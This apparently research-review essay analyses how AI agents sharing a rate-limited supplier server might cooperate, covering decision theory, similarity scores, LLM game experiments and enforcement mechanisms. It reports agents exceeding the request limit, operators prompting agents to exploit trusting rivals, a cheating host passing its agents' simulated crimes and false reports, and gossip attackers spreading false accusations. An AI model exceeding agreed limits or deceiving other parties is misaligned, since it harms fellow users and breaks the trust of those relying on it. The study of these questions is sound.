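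AI agents fit this picture better than siblings do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways agents come to behave alike. They may share an origin, as when several run on the same base model, or separately arrive at similar solutions to a similar task.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so even exact copies sometimes act differently, but they share the same probability of each action. As Roemer's test showed, the best shared probability of honouring the limit is 1, so the copies still do best by always honouring it.

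### What a choice indicates and what it brings about

Whether reasoning alike gives agents a good reason to cooperate depends on how an agent should evaluate its options. Under evidential decision theory, an agent takes the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken, counting everything the action indicates about the world. Under causal decision theory, it counts only what the action causes.

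Let *h* be the chance that the other purchasing agent honours the limit if this one does, and *g* the chance that it honours the limit if this one exceeds it. An evidential agent expects a payoff of 2*h* from honouring the limit and 1 + 2*g* from exceeding it, so it honours the limit when *h* − *g* is greater than 1/2. Between exact twins, *h* − *g* is 1. A causal agent accepts that the two choices are correlated, but its own choice can't change the other agent's, so it uses the same probability that the other will honour the limit for both options. The dominance argument then applies, and the agent exceeds the limit even against its twin.

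The causal side can point out that the rival's decision is already fixed, or at least that this agent can't affect it. A friend who could see the rival's choice and wanted this agent to earn as much as possible would recommend exceeding the limit, whatever the rival had chosen. It would be odd for the agent to do the opposite just because it can't see that choice itself.

Causal theorists also argue that evidential reasoners mistake symptoms for causes. In the standard example, the Smoking Lesion, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. Smoking is evidence that one has the gene, but quitting doesn't remove it. The essay reports a related complaint from an economist, who called cooperation with a twin a kind of motivated reasoning. The agent wants its rival to cooperate, so it talks itself into believing that the rival will.

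Defenders of evidential reasoning point out that everyone, including causal theorists, predicts that two evidential twins will earn 2 each and two causal twins 1 each. They add that the dominance argument depends on an outcome twins can't produce, in which one agent exceeds the limit and the other honours it. They also argue that until an agent has decided, its own deliberation is its best evidence of how similar agents decide, and that a causal agent ignores this evidence. In the gene case, they reply that a smoker can notice the craving before choosing, so the choice gives no more evidence of the gene.

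Causal decision theorists reply that the evidential twins were lucky in their partners, and that each gave up 1 because it could have earned 3. Evidential decision theorists answer that an agent whose twin mirrors it could never have earned 3.

Neither side has a decisive argument. The reply about the craving can also be used to argue against cooperation, because an agent that has already watched many of its copies play knows most of what its own choice could reveal. Meulemans and colleagues favor evidential reasoning for agents that model themselves as part of the world they predict. They also cite the philosopher Arif Ahmed, whose examples show causal agents choosing inconsistently over time.

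An operator can leave the dispute unsettled but needs to know how the agents it meets will reason. An evidential agent that keeps to the limit earns 0 when paired with a causal agent, however similar the two are in other ways.

### How much similarity is enough

Few agents meet an exact copy. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, extend the argument to partial similarity. Let *b* be the chance, from one agent's point of view, that another agent will depart from a common strategy in the same way if it does. A strategy *s* that both agents follow is a *b*-similarity equilibrium if, for every alternative *s′*,

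payoff(*s*, *s*) ≥ payoff(*s′*, *s′* with probability *b*, otherwise *s*).

An agent considering a switch assumes that the other agent will switch too with probability *b* and will otherwise carry on as before. When *b* is 0, this is the ordinary test for a Nash equilibrium. When *b* is 1, each agent in effect chooses for everyone, as in Roemer's Kantian equilibrium.

Suppose both purchasing agents honour the limit and earn 2. An agent that considers exceeding it expects 1 if the other does the same and 3 if not:

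1*b* + 3(1 − *b*) = 3 − 2*b*.

This is less than 2 when *b* is greater than 1/2. When both agents are exceeding the limit, one that switches to honouring it expects 2*b*, which is more than 1 under the same condition. Honouring the limit is therefore the only equilibrium when *b* is above 1/2, and exceeding it is the only one when *b* is below 1/2.

The threshold is what an agent loses by honouring the limit (1) divided by what the other agent gains (2). If the other agent gained 5, a *b* above 1/5 would be enough. For the same reason, a provider of shared advice gains by recommending compliance only if it guides more than half the market.

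In larger groups the general guarantee weakens quickly. Kundu and colleagues prove that in a symmetric game with *n* players, an agent in such an equilibrium earns at most

*R*(1 − *b*<sup>*n*−1</sup>)

less than it would if everyone played the best common strategy, where *R* is the gap between its highest and lowest possible payoffs. In the running example *R* is 3. With *b* at 0.95, the possible loss is 0.15 for two agents, 0.29 for three and 1.11 for ten. For ten agents the guarantee is empty, because moving from universal compliance to universal breach costs only 1.

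How much this matters depends on the game. On the purchasing agents' server, each agent that honours the limit helps the others a little. An agent that switches can therefore expect a return of 2*b* from those that switch with it, however many agents share the server, and the threshold stays at 1/2. In a public goods game where the pot always grows by half, the threshold rises from 1/2 for three players to 0.63 for ten, and approaches 2/3 in very large groups. The worst case is a server that stays fast only if every agent honours the limit. If every agent is exceeding it, switching helps only if all the others switch at once, which has probability *b*<sup>*n*−1</sup>. At 0.95 similarity, this reasoning could lead a group of 14 agents to start honouring the limit, but not a group of 15.

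Partial similarity can also leave agents with no stable policy. In one of Kundu and colleagues' games, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Below a similarity of 1/2, a seller gains by undercutting any shared price above 2. But above 2/5, a seller at a shared price of 2 expects to gain by jumping to 5. Between 2/5 and 1/2, therefore, no shared price is stable. A request limit that agents can exceed by a little or a lot might also have ranges of similarity with no stable policy.

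Kundu and colleagues use *b* to describe how language models choose, and leave open whether an ideal agent should choose that way. A strict causal decision theorist would ignore *b* and exceed the limit.

### What nine models did with a similarity score

To see whether models reason like this, Kundu and colleagues had nine of them play a single Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They told each model to maximise its own points and gave it a percentage for how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own. They defined similarity in the prompt as how alike the two agents' reasoning was about the same strategic problem. They varied the percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and collected ten decisions from each model at each step.

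When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Adding a similarity score changed the behaviour of most of them. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 all defected at 0 per cent similarity, reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent, and were still cooperating at 100. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout, and GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent similarity, in 70 per cent of its decisions, then fell back to never cooperating as similarity rose further.

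The models' written reasoning helps explain these differences. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker and to stop at the dominance argument. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes worked out an expected payoff at 80 per cent similarity and cooperated. At 100 per cent, it once reasoned that an identical agent would also see that defection was dominant, so both would defect. If both twins reason this way, the prediction comes true. Similarity makes an agent's choice informative about its twin's, but the agent has a reason to cooperate only once it compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection.

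Most cooperation came from self-interest. Nearly all the models' explanations weighed the model's own payoff, and few showed concern for the combined payoff. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of explanations. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit of cooperating so that the predicted threshold fell to 20 or 10 per cent, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost fully once the score reached somewhere between 10 and 30 per cent. With high reasoning effort, Gemini switched abruptly to cooperating at 50 per cent in the original game, as the theory predicts.

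Some of the others may have switched later because "80 per cent similar" is ambiguous. It can mean an 80 per cent chance that the rival copies the model's decision and otherwise decides independently, which gives a threshold of 50 per cent. It can also mean an 80 per cent chance that the two actions match and a 20 per cent chance that they are opposite. Then *h* is 0.8 and *g* is 0.2, and the threshold rises to 75 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 used this second calculation in the example that Kundu and colleagues print, comparing 1.6 for cooperating with 1.4 for defecting.

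Other changes in wording also affected cooperation. When the prompt gave the same information as a percentage of difference, Gemma cooperated only at 0 per cent difference and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but wasn't available.

With three players, cooperation mostly collapsed. Gemini still cooperated at high rates once similarity reached 60 per cent, but DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42 per cent of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating. The game was the three-agent server game in different units, so the predicted threshold was still 1/2. Kundu and colleagues suggest that the models may have been put off by the lower chance that both other players would cooperate, which is only 25 per cent at 50 per cent similarity. But in this game a player benefits even if only one of the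 others cooperates, so the models were apparently more pessimistic than the payoffs justified.

These were mostly small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may behave differently. An agent can also judge similarity for itself instead of being told a percentage. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report that agents built on large general-purpose models consistently settled into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they planned ahead optimally. Their explanation is that an agent infers from behaviour whether its partner is similar, then treats its own inclination to cooperate as a prediction of what the partner will do. They propose an "embedded equilibrium" to replace the Nash equilibrium for such agents. Kundu and colleagues note that these agents saw the full history of earlier play,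 so they had much more information than two purchasing agents meeting for the first time.

### Where the score comes from

Kundu and colleagues next told five of the models which test had supposedly produced the percentage in the prompt. The tests included questions on decision theory, moral dilemmas, personality, career interests and expert-level mathematics. The models were supposed to consider how relevant each test was, but their behaviour barely changed from one test to another.

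In two control conditions, the similarity score had nothing to do with the agents. The prompt explained that an outside process had flipped a coin or rolled a die for each agent, ignoring anything the agent wrote, and then counted how often the two random sequences matched. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated this score as noise, and even they cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when it reached 100 per cent. Gemini and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to it much as they did to the other scores. GPT 5.4 mini defected regardless of the score. Kundu and colleagues conclude that a similarity score may work merely as a "persuasive label".

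They then calculated real scores for four of the tests and let the models play using those scores. They measured similarity both by how often two models gave matching answers and by asking one model to assess the other's answers and explanations. An average payoff of 1 would mean that everyone defected, and 2 that everyone cooperated.

| Test behind the score | Average payoff, matching answers | Average payoff, similarity judged by the models |
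|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Decision theory | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Expert-level questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The expert questions produced almost no cooperation under the matching measure, because the models often answered hard problems differently. Two models that fail at different mathematics questions could still handle a request limit in the same way. When the models judged similarity themselves, they rated it high even on these questions. Their scores depended more on which model was judging than on the test or the partner.

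A high rate of agreement doesn't establish a high *b* either. Two agents that answer yes-or-no questions at random agree half the time, though neither's answer is evidence of the other's. If two agents share an answer with probability *b* and otherwise answer at random, their agreement rate is *b* + (1 − *b*)/2, so they must agree on 75 per cent of the questions for *b* to reach 1/2. Easy questions raise the agreement rate further. Some of the moral dilemmas are easy, such as whether a lifeguard should rescue a drowning swimmer. Nearly any two models will agree on that, even if they would treat the supplier's server quite differently.

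GPT 5.4 mini had mostly high similarity scores with the other models, but it defected at every similarity level. A partner that cooperated because of a high score would have earned 0.

### Which decision theory models favour

If more models came to reason evidentially, similar agents would cooperate more often, and there is some evidence of a trend in that direction. DTBench, a benchmark that Epoch AI describes, contains 407 questions about decision theory with objectively correct answers, and another 130 that ask which choice a model favours. Many concern Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take only a closed box or also take an open box containing a small sum. A reliable predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would leave the open one. Evidential reasoning favours taking only the closed box, because doing so is a sign that it is full, while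 causal reasoning favours taking both, because the choice cannot change what is already inside. The political scientist Steven Brams and the philosopher David Lewis pointed out in the 1970s that a Prisoner's Dilemma against a similar opponent closely resembles this problem.

More capable models tend to favour the evidential answers. Oesterheld and others first found this pattern, and Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic found it again in its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7. But the models may not strictly follow evidential decision theory. A forum post, *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, reports that the major models of early 2026 took one box in Newcomb's problem but chose to smoke in the Smoking Lesion. Those choices fit functional decision theory better. An agent following that theory chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere the procedure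 runs, so it treats its choice as determining what a twin does or what an accurate predictor predicts, but not which genes it has.

Evidential and functional reasoning both recommend cooperation between two copies of one agent. They can differ when two agents merely resemble each other, because evidential reasoning counts any correlation that remains given what the agent already knows, while functional reasoning requires the agents to run something like the same procedure.

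Training can also push a model towards causal reasoning. Suppose a developer has many copies of a model play one another and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Within any group, exceeding the limit scores at least 1 more than honouring it, so training favours the copies that exceed it. When researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on Prisoner's Dilemmas this way, it became 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. The environment was artificial, and it's unclear how strong the effect would be in ordinary training. Still, a developer that wants its agents to cooperate with their copies can't assume that making them more capable will be enough.

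### The same model under different instructions

Two operators can license the same model and still deploy agents that aren't exact copies. Kundu and colleagues note that exact copies would need the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt. Of these, competing operators are most likely to differ in the prompt.

Prompts can change a model's behaviour a great deal, sometimes in unexpected directions. *More at Stake* (2026) had five models play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas under "selfish" and "cooperative" personas. When no payoff was greater than 1, all five cooperated more under the selfish persona. At larger payoff scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more under the cooperative one. An agent that knows it shares a model with its rival, but doesn't know the rival's prompt or how the rival's operator measures payoffs, therefore knows much less about how the rival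 will act than the shared model suggests.

Suppose two copies with the same instructions would switch policies together 80 per cent of the time. If 40 per cent of operators tell their agents to get to the stock first no matter what, those agents will exceed the limit regardless of what a cooperative copy concludes. If an agent can't tell which kind of rival it faces, *b* falls to 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, and honouring the limit is no longer in its interest.

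However, agents built on different models can also be similar enough to cooperate. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Cuhel, Za and Panos, 2026) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. It found that models cooperated more when they expected the other player to decide as they did, which made them seem to favour their own kind. They cooperated as much with a different model whose choices correlated with theirs as with a copy of themselves. This is sensible, because the payoffs depend on what the other player does, not on who trained it.

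The finding also bears on *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), in which models played a repeated public goods game under "collective", "neutral" or "selfish" prompts, and some were told that the other players were copies of themselves. According to Kundu and colleagues, this information changed how much the models contributed. A purchasing agent that reacts this way to the name of a rival's model may misjudge how the rival will behave. Cuhel and colleagues also found that the same instruction to be "rational" pushed different models in opposite directions, so operators who give their agents identical prompts could make them less alike.

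### A signal that changes when the policy changes

Even if the agents are twins, their operators are separate players. One operator can add a line to its prompt telling its agent to treat every rival as independent, and the other need not do the same. If the second operator's agent still believes that the two agents reason alike, its evidential reasoning leaves it open to exploitation, because it keeps to the limit while the first operator collects 3.

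A similarity score can prevent this only if it falls when one operator alone changes how its agent handles the limit. A score based on moral dilemmas need not fall, because an operator can add an instruction about request rates without changing the agent's answers to the dilemmas. Duclaux and colleagues showed that undetectable deviations of this kind make cooperation fail. A score based on how both deployed agents respond to requests from the actual supplier would do better.

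*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies a model in which each operator submits a policy for its agent, and both policies then receive a number showing how differently they would make the decision at hand. If an operator makes its agent less cooperative, the difference rises, which causes the other agent to cooperate less. The analysis avoids the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory because it concerns the operators' choice of policy.

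For example, suppose each operator chooses a threshold, and its agent honours the limit if the difference it perceives is no greater than that threshold. The perceived difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. If both operators choose a threshold of 1, both agents always honour the limit. If one operator lowers its threshold to 0.9, the gap is 0.1, so its own agent honours the limit only 80 per cent of the time, while the other does so 90 per cent of the time. The operator gains 0.2 from its extra requests but loses 0.2 because the other agent honours the limit less often, so it still ends up with exactly 2.

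With the payoffs used so far, the arrangement is a fragile equilibrium, because an operator neither gains nor loses by making its agent slightly less cooperative. If honouring the limit gave the other agent 3 instead of 2, lowering the threshold would always leave the operator worse off. A less noisy signal wouldn't fix this by itself, because halving the range of the error speeds up both agents' responses equally.

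Difference signals can also lead to more equal outcomes than reading source code, which can support very unequal ones. Oesterheld and colleagues show that some difference signals can support very unequal outcomes too. But in symmetric games like the purchasing agents', where each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, the best equilibrium gives both operators the same payoff if the signal meets a few conditions. The main ones are that it treats the two players alike, that no policy appears closer to a given policy than an exact copy does, and that a large difference reveals little about the other policy. An operator doing worse than its rival could then catch up by submitting a copy of the rival's policy.

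The cooperative equilibrium is harder to reach by training. Oesterheld and colleagues had pairs of neural networks play a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, taking turns to improve against each other. In all 26 runs that started from random networks, the players ended up at or near mutual defection, because a network gains nothing by cooperating with similar opponents until its opponent does the same. They then trained each network beforehand to do well both against its own copy and against random opponents. With this preparation, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation. The average payoff was −2.77, compared with −1 for full cooperation and −5 for full defection. The networks cooperated almost completely after the preparatory training, but quickly lost part of that cooperation once they began adapting to each other.

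Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a mediator could supply the difference signal. The mediator would have to test both deployed purchasing agents on the request-limit choice, and retest them whenever an operator changed a model or prompt. The operators would then depend on an outside party, and a signal from a careless or dishonest mediator could lead their agents to trust an exploiter.

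## Enforcing the rule with repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Two purchasing agents that can't inspect each other and don't reason alike may still keep to the request limit if breaking it has consequences. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that four changes to a game can each make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, even among agents that care only about their own payoffs. The agents can meet the same partner repeatedly, meet changing partners whose records they can read, hand their choice to a mediator, or sign a contract that attaches payments to actions. Unlike the similarity signals that Kundu and colleagues tested, none of these requires the agents to resemble each other. But each relies on something the single encounter lacks, and separate operators may not have it.

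### Meeting the same rival again

Suppose that after each encounter the two purchasing agents meet again with probability δ. Both follow a policy called grim trigger, which honours the limit until either agent exceeds it and then exceeds it in every later round. An agent that breaks the limit gains 1 at once, because it earns 3 instead of 2. It then loses 1 in each later round, because it earns 1 instead of 2. The average number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so the breach doesn't pay if

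δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

At a δ of 0.8, the agents expect four more rounds, so an agent that breaches the rule gains 1 now and loses an expected 4 later. If the payoff for exceeding the limit alone were 5, the immediate gain would be 3, and δ would have to be at least 3/4 to deter a breach. The same arithmetic applies if the agents are certain to meet again but their operators value next round's payoff at only δ times this round's.

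Grim trigger is one case of a more general result, the folk theorem, which Conitzer and Oesterheld describe as a collection of theorems about which payoffs repetition can sustain. If players care enough about the future, an equilibrium can produce almost any combination of payoffs that gives each more than the minimum it can secure for itself, much as Tennenholtz's programs can. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible but also allows many other equilibria.

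Repetition no longer enforces the limit if the agents know which round is the last. If both know that their tenth encounter is the last, both exceed the limit in it, because there is no later round to protect. Nothing they do in the ninth can then change the tenth, so both exceed the limit in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Cooperation also fails if only one operator knows, because an operator that plans to change supplier next week has a δ of 0, even if its rival still believes the figure is 0.8.

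Grim trigger also works badly when breaches are reported by mistake. Suppose δ is 0.9, so that the agents expect ten rounds in all, and each round has a 5 per cent chance that a faulty usage log shows a breach where there was none. Permanent retaliation then destroys about 31 per cent of the gain from cooperating. Retaliating for two rounds and then returning to the limit loses only about 8 per cent. This still deters deliberate breaches, because the retaliation lowers a cheat's payoff by about 1.5 on average, more than the 1 it gains from the breach.

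Conitzer and Oesterheld worry that cooperation of this kind can disappear suddenly. They describe a model in which players on a network hear about defections from their neighbours and retaliate. As conditions gradually change, the largest group that can sustain cooperation suddenly shrinks from all the players to none.

On a shared server, the agents first have to find out who broke the limit. Neither purchasing agent sees the other's requests, only a slow response, which could have other causes, so the supplier would have to publish each account's usage. Even then, retaliation in a larger group also harms agents that kept to the limit, because exceeding it slows the server for everybody. With 101 agents, an agent that breaks the limit under grim trigger still gains 1 and then loses 1 in every later round, but if one agent ignores that threat, the retaliation can bring all the others down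 to 1.

### Meeting strangers with a record

In a large market, an agent may never meet the same rival twice. Economists and biologists distinguish direct reciprocity, in which an agent rewards those that have helped it, from indirect reciprocity, in which it rewards those that have helped others. Under indirect reciprocity, whichever agent next deals with a rule-breaker punishes it.

If every agent honours the limit only with partners in good standing, a breach again gains 1 now and forfeits 1 in each later round, so the threshold stays the same. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives a general version for a game in which one agent gives up *c* so that another gains *b*. Cooperation can be an equilibrium if agents weight the next round by at least *c*/*b*, which is 1/2 for the purchasing agents. Zhu and colleagues also prove that self-interested agents will always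 defect if only the two participants in an encounter see what happened, or if everyone knows which round is the last.

A record of each agent's own past actions isn't quite enough, because it doesn't show whether an agent exceeded the limit to cheat or to punish a cheat. Suppose agent A meets agent B, which cheated its previous partner. A should punish B by exceeding the limit, which would earn A 1. But if later partners see only that A exceeded the limit, they will treat A as a cheat, and at a δ of 0.8 A will lose 4. A does better by honouring the limit and accepting 0, so B earns another 3 and goes unpunished.

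A rule known as standing fixes this. An agent loses its good standing only by exceeding the limit with a partner that was itself in good standing. To apply the rule, an agent has to know about its partner's earlier partners, their partners, and so on back to the beginning. Tewolde and colleagues prove that with these complete records, cooperation is an equilibrium in which agents would want to carry out their threats. If agents see only their partners' own actions, they prove only that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, which may rest on threats no agent would want to carry out.

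Agents also have to agree about who is in good standing. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), Christian Hilbe and colleagues showed in 2018 that eight leading reputation rules can become unstable when information is private, noisy and incomplete, because agents' observations diverge. An agent that punishes a suspected cheat then looks like a cheat itself to agents who thought the other was in good standing.

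Gossip can supply part of the missing record. Zhu and colleagues tested eight language models in a game where no pair met more than once and the recipient could tell everyone what its partner had done. Without gossip, six of the eight models never cooperated. With it, DeepSeek-V3.1 cooperated every time in its reasoning mode, o4-mini 98 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 60 per cent. Most models also earned more than a pair of attackers that always defected, praised each other and spread false accusations. Cooperation fell sharply when the researchers replaced the written gossip with a 1 or 0 and didn't tell the agents which meant good, so in that test a record helped only if the agents already shared a way of interpreting it.

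Reputation does little to deter an agent that can discard it. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that AI agents may lack stable reputations because people can start and end them at will. If every new account begins in good standing, an operator can exceed the limit, open another account and earn 3 each time. A high enough fee for new accounts removes this incentive. At a δ of 0.8, the fee must be at least 1.25, because there is a one in five chance that the operator will never need the new account. Alternatively, everyone could exceed the limit with a newcomer for its first two rounds. This also deters operators from repeatedly cheating and opening new accounts, but honest newcomers lose just as much.

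### Handing the choice to a mediator

A mediator is a third party to which agents may hand their choice, and which acts by a publicly known plan depending on who has done so. Let the plan be to honour the limit for both agents if both delegate, and to exceed it on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. Each purchasing agent now has three options, with these payoffs to its operator:

| | Other agent honours | Other agent exceeds | Other agent delegates |
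|---|---|---|---|
| **This agent honours** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **This agent exceeds** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **This agent delegates** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating earns as much as exceeding the limit if the other agent acts for itself, and 1 more if the other agent delegates too. Delegating is therefore never worse than exceeding the limit and sometimes better, which game theorists call weak dominance. The operator can delegate without trusting its rival or expecting to meet it again.

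Both agents exceeding the limit is still an equilibrium, because an agent gains nothing by delegating alone. It also loses nothing, so an operator that sees even a slight chance of its rival delegating should delegate too. This depends on how the mediator acts for a lone delegator. If the mediator kept to the limit, the delegator would get 0 against a rival that exceeded it. The rival would get 3 by staying out and only 2 by joining, so it would not delegate.

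The mediator in the table also takes 3 from an agent that honours the limit without delegating, much as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator would. It can detect only who has delegated, so it can't tell an honest outsider from an exploiter.

In large groups, a mediator must either be fragile or allow free riding. Among 101 agents, a single refusal can stop a mediator that honours the limit only if all of them delegate. A mediator that acts once 52 have delegated can withstand up to 49 refusals, and no delegator gains by leaving when exactly 52 have joined. But each of those 52 earns 1.02, barely more than the 1 it would get if everyone exceeded the limit, while the 49 agents that stayed out each earn 2.04.

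The agents also have to trust the mediator to follow its plan. A dishonest one could keep to the limit for one client and exceed it for another, giving them 0 and 3. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, tested what happens when a central party like this cheats. In their simulated town, agents from three organisations could steal from one another or set fire to buildings, and one organisation hosted the system that decided which actions were allowed. There were no crimes when the host was honest. When it cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. The other organisations' agents kept filing complaints but never proposed removing the host's agents, although the rules allowed it.

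Hyland-Wood and colleagues then replaced the host with a signed record that each organisation checked for itself against an agreed rule. The same attempts at cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs. Two of the researchers designed the protocol behind the record, though they registered their plans in advance and published their code and data. The result shows that a shared record can replace a trusted host, but the agents had no means of attacking the protocol itself, so it doesn't show whether the record would survive a determined attack.

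### Paying for a breach

Suppose both operators sign a contract that makes an agent pay *t* to the other operator if it exceeds the limit while the other agent honours it. The payoffs become:

| | Other agent honours | Other agent exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **This agent honours** | 2 | *t* |
| **This agent exceeds** | 3 − *t* | 1 |

If *t* is greater than 1, an agent earns more by honouring the limit, whatever the other does. At 1.5, for instance, it earns 2 instead of 1.5 when the other honours the limit, and 1.5 instead of 1 when the other exceeds it. If both comply, neither pays the other. Once both operators have signed, honouring the limit is the only equilibrium, which isn't true of repetition, reputation or the mediator. The remaining risk is that an operator refuses to sign, in which case the contract has no effect and both go back to earning 1.

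The required payment rises when breaches are hard to prove. If the supplier's logs show only one breach in four, *t* has to be more than 4. If they also falsely show a breach by an honest agent 5 per cent of the time, *t* has to be more than 5. In general, *t* must exceed 1 divided by the difference between the detection rate and the false-positive rate. Large payments are harder to collect, especially from an operator that can close its account and disappear. Operators could pay deposits, but the contract would then also depend on a trusted third party to hold them.

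Interpreting an agreement can also require a third party. Wyse and colleagues had pairs of language models cross a board of coloured tiles on which each move used up a chip of the matching colour. Neither player had chips of the other's colour, so they could agree beforehand who would supply the chip for which tile. In one version, software carried out the agreement automatically, and a player that couldn't supply the chips it owed scored 0. In another, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and a separate model read the whole negotiation at each turn to decide whether the agreement covered the move. They found that contracts could produce better results than trading alone. The automatic version should suffice for a request limit, but two operators that agree to "avoid excessive traffic" would also have to agree on a judge.

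The four mechanisms differ in how much they add to a situation in which agents can't communicate, bind themselves or share a controller:

| Mechanism | What separate operators need | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Lasting identities and a view of each other's past actions | A future, but no communication or agreement |
| Reputation | Identities that are costly to replace, a readable record and shared standards for judging it | Communication through the record |
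| Mediator | A third party that follows its published plan | A common controller for those who opt in |
| Contract | Proof of breaches and a way to enforce payment | Communication and a binding agreement |

### What six models did under each mechanism

Tewolde and colleagues released *CoopEval* in April 2026 as the first comparative study of these mechanisms. They tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each model played against every combination of the others and was told to maximise its own points. The researchers collected more than 50,000 decisions.

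The models played a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the purchasing agents' (3, 2, 1 and 0) and a three-player public goods game. They also played the traveller's dilemma, which is the two-seller pricing game that Kundu and colleagues also used, and a trust game, in which one player decided whether to invest with another, who decided whether to share the returns.

Under repetition and reputation, each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, and the models saw the last three rounds. One form of reputation showed only what a partner had done and how its opponents had acted towards that partner. The other also showed those opponents' histories, which are needed to apply the standing rule. For mediators and contracts, each model proposed a design, all the players voted, and they then played under the winning design.

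To compare the games, Tewolde and colleagues scaled the payoffs so that 0 per cent means everyone defected and 100 per cent means everyone cooperated. They also used replicator dynamics to simulate a market in which users gradually switch to the models that earn most.

| Mechanism | Share of the cooperative gain | Share after selection | Average payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
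| None | 7% | 2% | 1.10 |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% | 1.77 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | Not tested | 1.41 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 23% | Not tested | 1.36 |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% | 1.83 |
| Contract | 80% | 100% | 1.84 |

Every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost all the time when there was no mechanism. Models without reasoning defected too, although earlier studies had attributed defection to training models to reason. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and selection soon eliminated it.

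Defection was less uniform in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), where groups of agents running the same model decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to a common pot, with no manager and no communication. The cooperation rate was 100 per cent for Claude, 96 for Gemini, 64 for DeepSeek, 16 for Grok and 0 for Qwen. Claude contributed only half its tokens on average, so "cooperation" was less demanding there than in a game with two options. Even so, a designer shouldn't assume that a model will behave the same way in one social dilemma as in another.

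Without a mechanism, defectors earned more and spread through selection. With repetition, a mediator or a contract, the models that cooperated with other cooperators earned the most, so cooperation spread instead. Operators of the purchasing agents who copy whatever earns most could therefore strengthen a shared policy, provided a working mechanism is already in place. But selection was limited to the six models in the study, so the simulation did not test what happens when an operator builds an agent to exploit the mechanism.

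### Why mechanisms that are equal in theory gave different results

Full cooperation is an equilibrium under all of these mechanisms, and the 80 per cent chance of another round is well above the threshold of 1/2 needed to sustain it. The differences in the results therefore come from how the models played.

A signed contract requires the least of an agent because, if the payments are right, honouring the limit is best whatever the others do, and the agent doesn't have to predict their choices. Only one player needs to propose a good contract. In the tests, 81 per cent of the contracts proposed in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 94 per cent of those in the public goods game made cooperation at least weakly dominant. Players nearly always signed the contract that won the vote.

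Mediators did about as well as contracts in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the traveller's dilemma and the trust game. Nearly all of the gap between them came from the three-player public goods game, in which contracts achieved 88 per cent of the cooperative gain and mediators 47 per cent. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to a good mediator, and a group of three has more players who might fail to. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best option but still chose partly at random to stay unpredictable. The gap closed after selection removed these models.

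For repetition to work, an agent has to take a risk in the first round and then respond sensibly. The models did this in the trust game, where they achieved 89 per cent of the gain, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they achieved 77 per cent. They achieved only about a third in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, where GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round.

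The models handled reputation worst. They expressed uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58 per cent of their explanations, far more than under the other mechanisms. They reliably punished defectors, defecting 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner that had just defected. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history, which gives an agent little reason to build a good record.

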